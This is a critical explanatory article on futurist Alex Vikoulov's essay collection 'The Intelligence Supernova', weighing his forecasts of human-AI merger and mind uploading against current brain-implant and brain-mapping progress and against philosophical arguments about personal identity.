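# Alex Vikoulov on merging humans with AI, mind uploading and "The Intelligence Supernova"

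## Who is Alex Vikoulov, and what is "The Intelligence Supernova"?

The futurist Alex Vikoulov predicts that humans will merge with artificial intelligence (AI), first by connecting their brains to computers and later, over some decades, by moving their minds out of their brains altogether. He expects those minds to join with intelligent machines in a single conscious global mind, which he calls the Syntellect.

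Vikoulov is a Russian-American writer who came to this subject from finance. He studied humanities at Tomsk State University and started work in 1990 as a statistical analyst at Incombank, according to *Alex M. Vikoulov*, a profile on the site of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with technological threats to human survival. He ran Sibmarket Financial, an early Russian hedge fund, until 1994, when he emigrated to the United States at 24. In 1999 he graduated from Armstrong University with degrees in finance and economics. He then worked as a consultant at Prudential Securities and managed the San Francisco office of the payments company First Data. The only position the profile lists at an AI company is chief financial officer of a startup named NeuroMama. Vikoulov also blogs on the foundation's site, so the profile probably follows his own account. It lists no training in neuroscience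 or computer science. His predictions rest on his reading and arguments rather than his own laboratory work, though that doesn't make them wrong.

His books come from Ecstadelic Media Group, a publishing and public-relations company in Burlingame, California, where he is chief executive and editor-in-chief. The company calls him its founder, while the Lifeboat Foundation says he began at the company as creative director and news editor and became chief executive only in January 2020. Either way, he is in effect his own publisher and did not have to persuade an outside press that the material was sound.

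Vikoulov calls himself a "transhumanist singularitarian" and a "cosmist", among other things. Cosmism was a Russian philosophical movement of the early twentieth century whose followers hoped to use technology to settle the stars, abolish death and bring back the dead. Many of Vikoulov's ideas that sound like they came from Silicon Valley are older than it. Antonin Tuynman, a chemist and patent examiner who writes about AI and Hindu philosophy, discusses cosmism at the start of his foreword to Vikoulov's main book, which the Lifeboat Foundation reprinted as *Masterpiece*.

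### The collection

"The Intelligence Supernova" is a book of essays subtitled "Cybernetic Transhumanism, The Simulation Singularity & The Syntellect Emergence". Ecstadelic released it as an e-book on 1 September 2019 and as an audiobook on 7 July 2025. A computer-generated voice reads the audiobook, which is a little under five and a half hours long.

Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Vikoulov's "cybernetic" transhumanism relies mainly on computing. He envisions artificial replacements for brain cells and direct links between brains and networks, more than drugs or gene editing.

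The Simulation Singularity is Vikoulov's name for the moment when artificial worlds become rich enough to live in. Goodreads carries fourteen extracts from *The Intelligence Supernova*. In one, Vikoulov asks readers to imagine making several copies of themselves, sending them to different virtual worlds and then merging them, so that one person remembers all the adventures. He describes this as experience gaining an extra dimension, though it is hard to tell how literally he means "dimension". In another extract, he suggests that within a few decades each of us might run a private universe, with physics indistinguishable from our own or changed to suit our preferences.

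The Syntellect Emergence is the joining of all these minds into one.

Neither Ecstadelic's catalogue nor the audiobook's listing includes a table of contents, so the foreword is the best guide to the order of the argument. In it, Tuynman (2019) says that *The Intelligence Supernova* moves from the present through longer lives and merging with machines to mind uploading, which means moving or copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer. By Tuynman's account, nearly all the scenarios Vikoulov considers end in the single global mind. Along the way, the book discusses how to give machines a morality, with merging humans and AI as one of several strategies. Tuynman reports that Vikoulov is optimistic about this because he thinks AIs will probably lack the fear and ego that make humans vicious, and so will lean towards altruism. The book closes with an attempt to reconcile science and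 spirituality.

Three of the fourteen extracts concern psychedelics, a subject the subtitle doesn't mention. In one of them, Vikoulov introduces "ecstadelics", digital technologies that would reproduce the effects of LSD or DMT without the drug. The publisher's name evidently comes from the same root.

Little of this was new in September 2019. The collection is the third of four short books that Ecstadelic published between April and November 2019 as "The Science and Philosophy of Information". In its press release for the fourth book, *Theology of Digital Physics* (2019), the company says it adapted the series for a general audience from "The Syntellect Hypothesis", a treatise Vikoulov had published in January 2019. The treatise's 2020 edition is 525 pages long. Between 2020 and 2022, Ecstadelic published another series of five e-books, whose titles match those of the treatise's five parts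 almost word for word.

Parts of the collection are older still. Ecstadelic Media Group's website dates an essay by Vikoulov on mind uploading to November 2016, and the essay shares whole passages with the book. Some of the book's forecasts therefore date from well before chatbots made AI a household subject. The differences between the two texts are small, but some matter. The essay says Vikoulov expects uploading to be "more or less" a non-invasive and seamless process, while the book omits "more or less". The free essays are still a fair substitute for a reader without the book. His most recent book, "SUPERALIGNMENT" (February 2026), recasts merging with AI as a way to make it safe.

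### The vocabulary

Vikoulov uses a mixture of standard terms and words of his own, and the standard ones come first because his own depend on them.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans can. Superintelligence is an AI, or a combination of human and machine, far more capable than any human in nearly every field. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. If such a device gave someone constant access to outside computing that worked as an added part of their mind, futurists would call that computing an exocortex.

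The technological singularity is a predicted point at which self-improving intelligence changes the world faster than humans can foresee. An AI that can improve its own design becomes better at designing AI, so the next improvement comes sooner or is larger, and the process may become too fast for anyone to follow. In his foreword, Tuynman compares the result with the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms some 540 million years ago. Vikoulov makes the same comparison in an essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's site.

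His own coinages begin with the Syntellect, from the Greek for "together" and the Latin for "intelligent". Vikoulov (2019), in *33 Crucial Terms Every Futurist, Transhumanist and Philosopher Should Know Going Forward*, a glossary to his treatise, defines it as a unified mind of civilisation that takes in every individual mind, natural or artificial, through information networks. Other writers had already described the internet as a "global brain" that links people and machines into one system for processing information. Vikoulov adds that this brain will become self-aware. In the glossary, his Syntellect Hypothesis is that a complex intelligent system turns into a self-aware superorganism once the "intellectual synergy" of its parts passes a threshold. He calls this a phase transition, the physicist's term for an abrupt change, such as steadily cooled water turning to ice.

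Physicists can measure temperature and know the freezing point, but Vikoulov's glossary entry gives no value for his threshold and no way to measure synergy, so nobody could use it to tell whether the world is close to waking up. He has grown more confident all the same. In a post marking seven years since the first edition of *The Syntellect Hypothesis*, he describes the idea as "a working hypothesis under active experimental validation" but names no experiment. He points instead to AI's change from a tool into a "cognitive co-actor", which is good evidence that machines are becoming more capable but hardly any evidence that a network of people and machines can become conscious.

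Vikoulov uses "Intelligence Supernova" less consistently than his other terms. In one extract from the collection, it means the coming explosion of intelligence, which he also calls the Syntellect Emergence and says others call the technological singularity. But people who expect a singularity usually mean machines that improve themselves, and whether humans take part is an open question. Someone who equates the singularity with the merger can read every sign of fast progress in AI as a sign that we are about to merge with it. When he announced the audiobook, Vikoulov defined the supernova more loosely as a rapid growth of artificial and no longer biological minds, from which a single mind spanning the planet "may" emerge before long. This version is easier to defend because it allows for an explosion without a merger.

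Cyberhumanism is Vikoulov's name for posthumanism, the stage he expects to displace transhumanism around 2035. A cyberhuman is a person who has reached that stage. He uses "cybernetic immortality" to mean indefinite survival as a mind that no longer depends on a biological body. In the glossary, he writes that death becomes optional for someone who has a back-up copy of their consciousness stored online and most of their mind running on something other than a brain.

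### One universal consciousness

Vikoulov's forecasts rest on a claim about what consciousness is. In his essay on mind uploading, he writes that there is "only one Universal Consciousness". In his view, a nervous system filters this consciousness down to one person's point of view, so each seemingly private mind is a local part of something everybody shares. He thinks any "container" could host a unit of consciousness if its network of information patterns is integrated and complex enough, and he names future AGIs as candidates. In the glossary he calls this position Experiential Realism, which holds that the objective world consists entirely of conscious agents and their experiences, with no unconscious particles or fields underneath. Philosophers would call this a form of idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental. Another essay on Ecstadelic Media Group's site calls the Universal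 Mind "the sole ontological primitive", meaning the one thing that everything else comes from, and concedes that these are radical claims.

Vikoulov assumes that a universal consciousness exists. No experiment has detected one, and he presents the idea as a summary of his views on a question where, he says, "there's no consensus". The glossary outlines an argument for it, which he takes from the physicist Richard Conn Henry's 2005 essay in *Nature*. The argument is that material particles do not exist independently of observation and observation happens in minds, so the universe may be entirely mental. The weak step is the claim that observation happens in minds. In ordinary physics, a detector in an empty room makes a measurement just as a person does, and most physicists see no need to bring in a mind.

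Still, anyone who grants the assumption will have little trouble believing that a computer could be conscious, or that billions of minds could fuse into one, because on this view those minds were never really separate. In one of the Goodreads extracts, Vikoulov describes the global mind as one "that we already share deep down anyway". Readers who reject the assumption will want separate reasons to believe each claim.

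### Reception

Only six people had rated the collection on Goodreads by the end of May 2026, with an average of 4.33 out of 5, and one had written a review. The audiobook's listing for *The Intelligence Supernova* also has one admiring review, from a listener who recommends it to fans of the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

The endorsements on Ecstadelic's books page are for "The Syntellect Hypothesis". Zoltan Istvan, who founded the US Transhumanist Party, calls the treatise "a powerful work", and Ediho Lokanga, a theoretical physicist, calls it "the work of a genius". In its press release *Gearing for the 2020 Vision of Our Cybernetic Future* (2020), the company says "futurists and academics alike" named the treatise the book of the year. Publishers choose which praise to print, so all this is weak evidence of what sceptical readers think of the ideas. Tuynman's foreword is weak evidence too, because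 Ecstadelic also publishes his books and Vikoulov wrote the forewords to two of them.

The most notable outside attention to Vikoulov came from the Polish daily Wyborcza, whose San Francisco correspondent, Magda Gacyk, interviewed him for an article in November 2021 about the spiritual side of Silicon Valley. Titovskaya (2021), in *Interview with futurist Alex Vikoulov on Cyber Spirituality*, reprinted the conversation on Ecstadelic's site. Gacyk asked whether the soul still has a place in a world of new technology, whether religions will die out, and what Vikoulov means by "self-divinization". He replied, among other things, that there is "really One Mind" and that humans are destined to become "cybergods". Her subject made it reasonable to focus on his beliefs. None of her five questions, as Ecstadelic printed them, is about whether the technology would work, so the interview doesn't test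 his forecasts.

There appear to be no independent or academic reviews of "The Intelligence Supernova", but scholars have criticised ideas that Vikoulov shares with other transhumanists. Burdett and Leung (2023), writing in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, object to the way transhumanists think about information. They propose an alternative that they believe does more justice to the physical world and to the distinction between the natural and the supernatural. They criticise transhumanism in general, but their objections seem to apply to Vikoulov, who holds that the physical world is made of experience and that humans will engineer their own godhood.

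## How and how soon does he expect humans to merge with AI?

Vikoulov expects the merger to begin with AI assistants and to end, a few decades later, with billions of people sharing one mind. He describes the path most fully in *Evolution of the Mind* (Vikoulov, 2016), the essay on uploading that he later reused in the collection. The essay's web page now advertises later books, so it has been edited since 2016. But most of the text probably dates from that year, because Vikoulov writes that Samsung had "recently acquired" the digital assistant company Viv, which happened in October 2016.

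### From AI assistants to one mind

In 2016 Vikoulov thought AI assistants would replace smartphones within a few years and take any form their owners liked, whether holographic, virtual or robotic. The assistants did arrive, but they mostly run on phones. Ecstadelic's site illustrates his idea with a short scenario, on the same page as its announcement *Barnes & Noble Press releases a new non-fiction book The Syntellect Hypothesis* (2019). The narrator has an assistant called Ava, which books him time to relive his childhood in virtual reality and changes the digital wallpaper to suit his mood.

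Vikoulov writes that through the assistants, the Global Brain of linked people and machines will "know us better than we know ourselves in all respects". He gives this as a reason why transferring a mind would be seamless.

It isn't a strong reason. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up. The diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it. An assistant that had listened to a person for twenty years would have much more information, but still only a record of what the person said and did.

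The exocortex comes next. Vikoulov describes it as a "de-cerebral" hemisphere that would communicate with the two biological ones, according to liveforever.club's *Alex Vikoulov summarises his Syntellect Hypothesis* (2020). People would use it to back up their thoughts and retrieve information from the cloud.

Artificial parts would then take over from neurons a few at a time, until no biology remained. Vikoulov allows for "some presently unseen trials and errors" along the way. In the essay he doesn't explain what an artificial neuron would consist of, how it would get into the brain, or how it would take over the thousands of connections of the cell it replaced. (Whether the person would survive the process is a separate question, which even a perfect artificial neuron wouldn't settle.)

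A mind that can exist without its brain isn't tied to one body. Vikoulov expects people to spread their identities over several bodies during a transitional period of a few decades. Someone might use a biological or cybernetic body in the physical world and several avatars at once in the Metaverse, the shared virtual world he thinks will succeed the internet. He calls such a person a "multividual".

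The last stage is fusion. In *The Syntellect Emergence*, Vikoulov (2016) says the decisive change will start once we have built human-level AI and replaced our phones and headsets with exocortices. People and machines will then integrate more and more closely until the whole civilisation will "feel like one nerve". Sotala and Valpola's academic paper *Coalescing Minds* treats a similar idea more cautiously. It describes a hypothetical process in which artificial links, perhaps through an exocortex, join two or more brains. At one extreme, the link would only improve communication. At the other, which Vikoulov predicts for everyone, it would turn several minds into one, like a split-brain operation in reverse.

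### The dates, and what he takes from Kurzweil

Vikoulov gives most of his dates in the essay and the one for ageing in a separate piece on immortality.

| When | What Vikoulov expects |
| --- | --- |
| Around 2029 | Medicine begins to reverse ageing, and average life expectancy starts to rise by more than a year every year |
| By 2030 | We "might have" brains connected to the cloud |
| The 2030s | Humans move away from biology, and by the end of the decade our thinking is "almost entirely non-biological" |
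| Around 2035 | Cyberhumanism displaces transhumanism, and mind uploading "could become a reality" |
| By mid-century | "Mind migration" for billions of enhanced humans |

These dates don't fit together perfectly. If human thinking is almost entirely non-biological by 2040, it's unclear what would be left for billions of people to migrate ten years later. The best way to reconcile them is to suppose that pioneers go first, and Vikoulov writes in the collection that the Intelligence Supernova won't happen to everyone at once.

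Vikoulov attributes the forecasts of cloud-connected brains and non-biological thinking to "surveyed experts" in AI and nanotechnology, but names no survey. Ray Kurzweil is the more obvious source. Vikoulov opens the passage on uploading with Kurzweil's prediction that anyone you talk to in 2035 will combine biological and non-biological intelligence, and Vikoulov gives the same date for cyberhumanism. The mechanism also looks like Kurzweil's. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (Martins, 2019) quotes a 2014 talk in which Kurzweil said that nanobots would connect our neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, to a synthetic one in the cloud. Vikoulov cites Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", the claim that exponential technologies bring ever faster change, as the reason to expect all this so soon.

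Vikoulov has kept the same calendar dates since 2016, but the predictions he states as a number of years from the present have moved later. In the 2016 essay, he predicted that most of us would be able to live like billionaires in virtual reality in 10 to 15 years, which meant 2026 to 2031. He repeated "10-15 years" in the 2019 book, which moved the range to 2029 to 2034.

### Forty doublings

Vikoulov thinks people find his timetable hard to believe because humans are "linear thinkers". He writes that forty ordinary steps take you forty steps away, while forty exponential steps take you a trillion steps away, enough to go to the Sun and back three times.

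The arithmetic is fine, and if anything Vikoulov understates the distance. If the first step is one metre long and each later step is twice as long as the one before, forty steps cover 2^40 − 1 metres, or about 1.1 billion kilometres. A round trip to the Sun is about 299 million kilometres, so that is enough for about 3.7 round trips.

But the example only shows what happens if something doubles forty times. It gives no reason to expect that brain technology will, and it leaves out how long each doubling takes. At two years each, forty doublings take 80 years.

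One useful measure of progress in brain technology is the number of neurons that researchers can record at once. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) recounts that Stevenson and Kording proposed a "Moore's law" for this number in 2011, with a doubling every 7.4 years. Using newer data, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the doubling time at 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging, in which researchers make neurons light up when they are active and film them. At these rates, forty doublings would take 208 years with electrodes and 64 with imaging.

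Based on these trends, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* predicts that by 2035 electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons will be commonplace and imaging will reach 10 million. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If the same trends continued, electrodes would need another 23 doublings to cover them all, which would take until about 2155. Imaging would need 13, which would take until about 2056.

The imaging figure is close to Vikoulov's mid-century date and is the best quantitative support these trends offer him, but the faster trend comes from animals. Imaging at this level of detail generally requires genetically altered neurons and a clear path for the light, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unworkable in living humans at present. Even in mice, scattered light prevents researchers from seeing single cells more than 1 to 1.5 millimetres below the brain's surface. Human implants follow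 the slower trend. Growth in computing helps researchers process what they record, but it doesn't make tissue more transparent or surgery easier.

Extrapolating this far ahead is shaky. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* puts recording every neuron in a mouse between 20 and 100 years away. That is a wide range, and a mouse's brain has only about a thousandth as many neurons as ours.

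### Centuries in a day

Vikoulov also predicts that after the merger, cyberhuman minds will run "thousands of times faster", so that one calendar day may feel like decades or even centuries. Unenhanced people would look almost static to them, "like houseplants to us".

At 1,000 times normal speed, a day would contain 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 years. At 9,000 times, it would contain about 25 years, so "decades" is roughly right at the top of the range. A century would require a speed-up of about 36,500 times, and "centuries" at least twice that. He is off by a factor of about ten, but whether any such speed-up is possible matters more.

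A simulated brain might run a thousand times faster than a biological one. Neurons in the human cortex typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second at rest, and electronic circuits switch many millions of times faster. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that even a simplified mouse brain would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the largest single graphics processor they considered had 288 gigabytes. Splitting the model across many processors makes communication between them the bottleneck. Researchers still struggle to simulate a brain on the scale of a mammal's in real time, let alone a thousand times faster.

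### What implants do now

Vikoulov expects human brains to be connected to the cloud in just over three years. The best-known company working on anything like this is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded with the aim of merging humans with AI. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company announced in November 2026 that more than 30 people had taken part in its work so far and that the US regulator had cleared it to start a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device.

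China has more patients, spread over several companies. Hong Bo, chief scientist of the Lingang Laboratory, told reporters in November that about 120 people in China have had an implant for over a month and still have it, according to 澎湃新闻's *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026). The article also credits one company, StairMed, with 42 long-term implants that penetrate the brain. China approved the first invasive brain-computer interface for clinical use in March 2026, according to Chu, in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*. By November, doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions for it.

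That makes about 150 people. There are others, such as the 10 patients that the company Synchron had reported a year earlier, but the world total is still tiny. To get from 150 to two billion by 2050, the number would have to double almost 24 times in 24 years. Neuralink alone went from 21 participants in January 2026 to more than 30 in November, so one doubling a year isn't drastically faster than the current pace. But small numbers are easier to double, and these are volunteers with severe disabilities. To reach two billion, very large numbers of healthy people would have to choose brain surgery.

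The implants give people with paralysis some control over machines. The approved Chinese device uses brain signals to control an air-powered glove that lets people with certain spinal cord injuries in the neck grasp things (脑机新声, 2026, *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人*). Neuralink's participants move cursors and operate computers. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists two active studies, one on controlling a computer and a robotic arm and one on decoding words from the brain activity of people who can hardly speak.

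Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, or one electrode for every 84 million neurons in the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the company reported a peak of 8 bits per second for cursor control, which is enough to pick one of 256 options every second. That rate is very useful to someone who can't move their hands, but it would be far too slow for a link to a second cortex. In one early participant, some of the threads slipped back after surgery, and the company had to adjust its software to keep the device working.

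An exocortex would have to send information into the brain as well as take it out, and the technology for sending it in is further behind. Neuralink still lists its human trial of artificial vision as upcoming, and the milestone it reports so far is an implant in a blind cat named Kaya. Doctors already stimulate human brains, for instance with deep brain stimulation, but this affects large groups of neurons at once, and none of these implants replaces a neuron.

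Vikoulov's 2030 forecast has already come true if we count a patient who browses the web with an implant as having a brain connected to the cloud. But on that generous reading, the forecast has no bearing on hybrid thinking.

His claim that the process will be "non-invasive and seamless" has less support. Methods that leave the skull closed, such as scalp electrodes and brain scanners, can't pick out individual neurons. Implanted electrodes can, but they require surgery and bring risks that doctors don't yet understand well. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviewed the published evidence and found neurological and wound complications around the time of surgery, changes in the devices over time, and the loss of functions that patients may have come to depend on. The studies are small, some patients are counted in more than one, and long-term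 follow-up is incomplete. Tu declines to treat any type of implant as generally safe.

### Brain maps and emulations

Moving a mind to a computer would require both a connection to the brain and knowledge of its contents detailed enough to reproduce them.

The largest brains that scientists have mapped completely, down to individual connections, belong to fruit flies. One such map covers about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, and took 33 person-years of checking by hand. Scientists have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. The largest is a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human fragment, as of autumn 2025, is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and the researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a complete human map would fill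 at least 2 zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

All these maps come from dead tissue. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, slice it and photograph the slices, so the method can't support a gradual transfer in which the person stays awake and well. It would suit uploading that destroys the original brain.

A map alone doesn't give you a working brain either. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and scientists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Forty years later, models of the worm can crawl and do some simple steering, but they don't reproduce everything it does. The most impressive result may be a fruit-fly model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. They took more than 127,000 neurons from the fly map, gave them all the same simple electrical behaviour and tuned only the overall strength of the connections. The model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions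 right, most of them about feeding and grooming.

Such a crude model works remarkably well, which is some encouragement for Vikoulov, because an upload could perhaps leave out most of the biology. But the model has no spontaneous activity, no body and almost none of the chemical signalling that changes how neurons behave, and the researchers tested it on well-understood circuits. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is still unresolved which details a faithful emulation needs, and they don't attempt to say whether an emulation would preserve someone's personality.

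### AI is pulling ahead

In AI, by contrast, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, the research group Epoch AI estimated in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026). At that rate, it halves roughly every three months.

Mapping brains has also become cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in today's money for the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. This 165-fold fall took nearly four decades, but would have taken two years at the pace Epoch AI measured. At $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and probably more because human neurons are larger and more tangled than those of a fish.

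The comparison is rough because benchmark scores and neurons are different kinds of things, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap this large. The gap undermines Vikoulov's predicted order of events, in which people acquire exocortices at about the time machines reach human-level intelligence, so the two become superintelligent together. If current trends hold, AI will get there long before more than a few people have a useful connection to it.

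Vikoulov could reasonably reply that current trends may not hold. He lists "rapid advancements in Strong AI" among the things that would make uploading possible, and very capable AI could speed up neuroscience, as AI has already begun to do. In 2018 a person needed about 11 hours to trace one neuron in a fly's brain. Within a few years, AI was doing most of the tracing, and the human work had fallen to 19 minutes per neuron. I expect further gains of this kind in mapping, which is mostly computation on images of dead tissue. Developing implants for living people is harder to speed up, because testing whether a device is still safe after twenty years takes about that long.

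## Is merging different from being replaced?

Even if the technology works at every stage Vikoulov describes, a person who begins the process may not still exist at the end of it. They could plausibly survive the gradual replacement of their neurons, but the last stage, in which minds fuse, looks more like giving way to a successor.

### Why Vikoulov thinks you would survive

Part of Vikoulov's confidence comes from the gradual process he describes in his essay on uploading. It would take decades, so nobody would go to sleep human and wake up as software. He also relies on his doctrine of universal consciousness, in which a brain only filters something everybody shares. If that is right, losing the brain needn't destroy what he calls our "core" self.

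Vikoulov described a thought experiment about fusion to Magda Gacyk, in the interview that Titovskaya reprinted. Humans upload their minds and fuse them into one "global hypermind", which includes future versions of you and him, with some original memories from each. He suggests that it is the future self of both of you. He grants that it would be "a completely new conscious entity" with only "faint echoes" of the two of you. But he compares this change to growing up, which we don't normally call the death of a child. He says you have outgrown your seven-year-old self, though many of that child's patterns persist in you.

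In the collection, Vikoulov sounds less sure that nothing is lost. He calls the event a "pseudo-death" for individual minds, in which you suddenly become "someone bigger". The term "pseudo-death" is accurate only if that bigger someone is still you.

### Schneider's objection

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts it, although she shares many of his hopes and describes herself as a transhumanist, as Horgan notes in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*. Her argument in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019) starts from essential properties, the characteristics a thing must have for as long as it exists. If an enhancement removes one of yours, you cease to exist, however intelligent the resulting being is. So you need to know what your essential properties are before merging, and philosophers disagree about that. If you are essentially your brain, replacing it with chips kills you.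 If you are essentially your memories and character, you may survive as long as the chips preserve them. If the self is an illusion, you never had a self that could survive.

Many transhumanists hold a version of the second view, which Schneider calls patternism. It holds that a person is a pattern of information processing and survives wherever that pattern runs. She tests it with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to scan his brain and transfer him to an android body. The scan succeeds, but Jake gets up from the scanner in his old body, still dying, while the android takes over his life. Both have Jake's pattern, so patternism implies that both are Jake. But they are two people who will go on to have different experiences, so having Jake's pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake.

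The obvious fix is to require that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. The man in the scanner is then the real Jake, and the android is someone else. Schneider concludes that this requirement would rule out surviving by any kind of uploading.

Here she goes too far. The condition rules out scanning a brain and starting a copy elsewhere, but it doesn't rule out replacing neurons with artificial ones in place, because the brain never jumps anywhere. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, discuss a case closer to Vikoulov's, an imaginary package called "Merge" that gradually moves a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. They think, more cautiously, that there is too much disagreement about identity to know whether such a package would extend a life or end it. Asking the customers afterwards wouldn't settle the question, because even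 a replica would have the customer's memories and would sincerely say that it had survived.

### One neuron at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers makes the case for gradual uploading that Vikoulov needs. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he supposes that silicon circuits replace 1% of a man's brain each month for 100 months, and that each circuit does exactly what the old tissue did.

Chalmers thinks Dave would probably stay conscious throughout, because he finds both alternatives hard to accept. If Dave's consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny component, perhaps a single neuron, would have to end it entirely. If it faded, a half-replaced Dave might have lost all experience of colour while still believing and saying that nothing had changed.

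He then asks whether the result is Dave. After one month it surely is, and after each later month he is the same person he was the month before. If *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*, so the man with no biological brain left is still Dave. One could object that one particular replacement kills him, or that he dies gradually. Chalmers points out that the second objection raises the question of whether we are gradually dying too, since our brains replace their own matter over the years.

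Chalmers is "reasonably confident" that gradual uploading is a form of survival, but he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain and run a copy. His argument makes that hesitation hard to justify, because if uploading over 100 months is safe, it is unclear why doing it in 100 seconds, or all at once, would not be. Philosophers are divided on the similar case of a teletransporter that rebuilds a traveller from new matter. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% that the traveller dies.

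In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2025), Clas Weber gives a reason why the speed of replacement might matter. A tree can survive the gradual replacement of its cells, but if all of them were replaced in an instant, we would have a new tree. Weber explains that a lasting object causes its own later states, and that new parts need time to become part of the object that does this causing. He imagines an object with 100 parts, in which a new part counts as established after three units of time. If one part is replaced per unit, 97 of the 100 are established after ten units. If ten are replaced per unit, only 70 are. If all are replaced at once, none are established, and the old object is gone.

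Chalmers and Weber both give good support for Vikoulov's replacement stage without assuming a universal consciousness. However, their arguments depend on artificial neurons that work perfectly, which nobody has.

His later stages are harder to defend on these grounds. Weber's argument requires a person to keep the same lasting hardware, but Vikoulov's digital minds move between bodies and virtual worlds. Sending a program to another machine normally means starting a copy there, which Weber thinks a person can't survive. Gradual uploading doesn't solve Jake's problem either. In the novel, the man with the old brain had the better claim to be Jake. But if Dave's mind were run on two new machines after 100 months, neither copy would have a better claim to be Dave than the other, and they couldn't both be Dave without being each other. This problem matters for Vikoulov because he looks forward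 to people making copies of themselves and merging them later.

Dave's circuits do only what his neurons did, but Vikoulov wants to enhance minds so that they run thousands of times faster. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider imagines someone adding one chip after another and asks, "At what point will you even be you?" Chalmers thinks the original person could survive even a complete overhaul, as long as it happens one component at a time with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage.

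### Parfit on copying and fusing

Derek Parfit answers the copying problem by arguing that identity isn't what matters. His 1971 paper "Personal Identity" considers an operation that divides one person into two, each with the original's memories and character. If only one of them had existed, we would say the original had survived. Parfit argues that the existence of the other can't turn survival into death, so the original has everything that matters in survival, twice over. To call the division death, he writes, is "to confuse nought with two". In *Reasons and Persons*, he argues that having a machine destroy you and build a replica is about as good as ordinary survival.

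If Parfit is right, the travelling and copied minds Vikoulov describes lose nothing important. But Parfit also holds that what matters in survival comes in degrees, which counts against Vikoulov's larger promises.

Parfit distinguishes psychological connectedness, which consists of direct links such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, from psychological continuity, which needs only an overlapping chain of such links. Continuity can therefore join two people who have no memories or aims in common. He suggests that connectedness matters more, though he admits that he hasn't fully argued this for people like us. He then imagines beings whose bodies last forever but whose memories and characters slowly change. They could call themselves immortal, but Parfit thinks they would do better to speak of a series of selves.

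Cybernetic immortality might be like that, only faster. A mind running 1,000 times faster could have little in common with the person who uploaded within a year, unless its memories and aims stayed unusually steady.

Parfit also imagines fusion, in which two people's bodies grow together while they are unconscious and one person wakes up who can remember living both lives. Compatible traits survive. If one person likes Palladio and plans to visit Venice, and the other likes Giotto and plans to visit Padua, the new person has both tastes and both plans. Conflicting traits weaken or cancel, so a Labour voter and a Conservative become a floating voter. Parfit compares fusion to marriage and concludes that it is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive.

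Vikoulov's fusion would have billions of partners, who could hardly all vet one another. If conflicting traits cancel, as Parfit supposes, few people's convictions would survive intact, and your plans would count for almost nothing beside everyone else's. The comparison with the seven-year-old fails here because you had only one childhood, while the global mind would have had billions. Parfit calls a later person linked to you only by a chain a "descendant self", and says that a remote one may be as distant from you as your great-great-grandson. That description seems about right for a mind that contains faint traces of you. Surviving in this way is better than leaving no trace, but it isn't the personal immortality that Vikoulov offers.

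### What universal consciousness adds

Vikoulov can reply that the core self survives fusion whole, because there was only ever one. Without this doctrine of a single self, uploads might still be conscious, gradual replacement might still preserve a person, and copying might still be harmless, but he would have no assurance that everyone fully survives becoming one mind.

If your core self is universal, as Vikoulov claims, it also survives an ordinary death, a botched upload, or an AI that wipes out humanity, so nobody would need an exocortex to live for ever. On his view machines could host it too, so a planet inhabited only by machines might still contain the self that matters. Merging would then be no different from being replaced.

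Vikoulov could answer that he also wants to preserve the local self, with its memories, attachments and sense of humour. Most people would agree. But that raises the question of how much of that self would survive, which Schneider, Chalmers and Parfit argue about. The idea of universal consciousness doesn't help to answer it.

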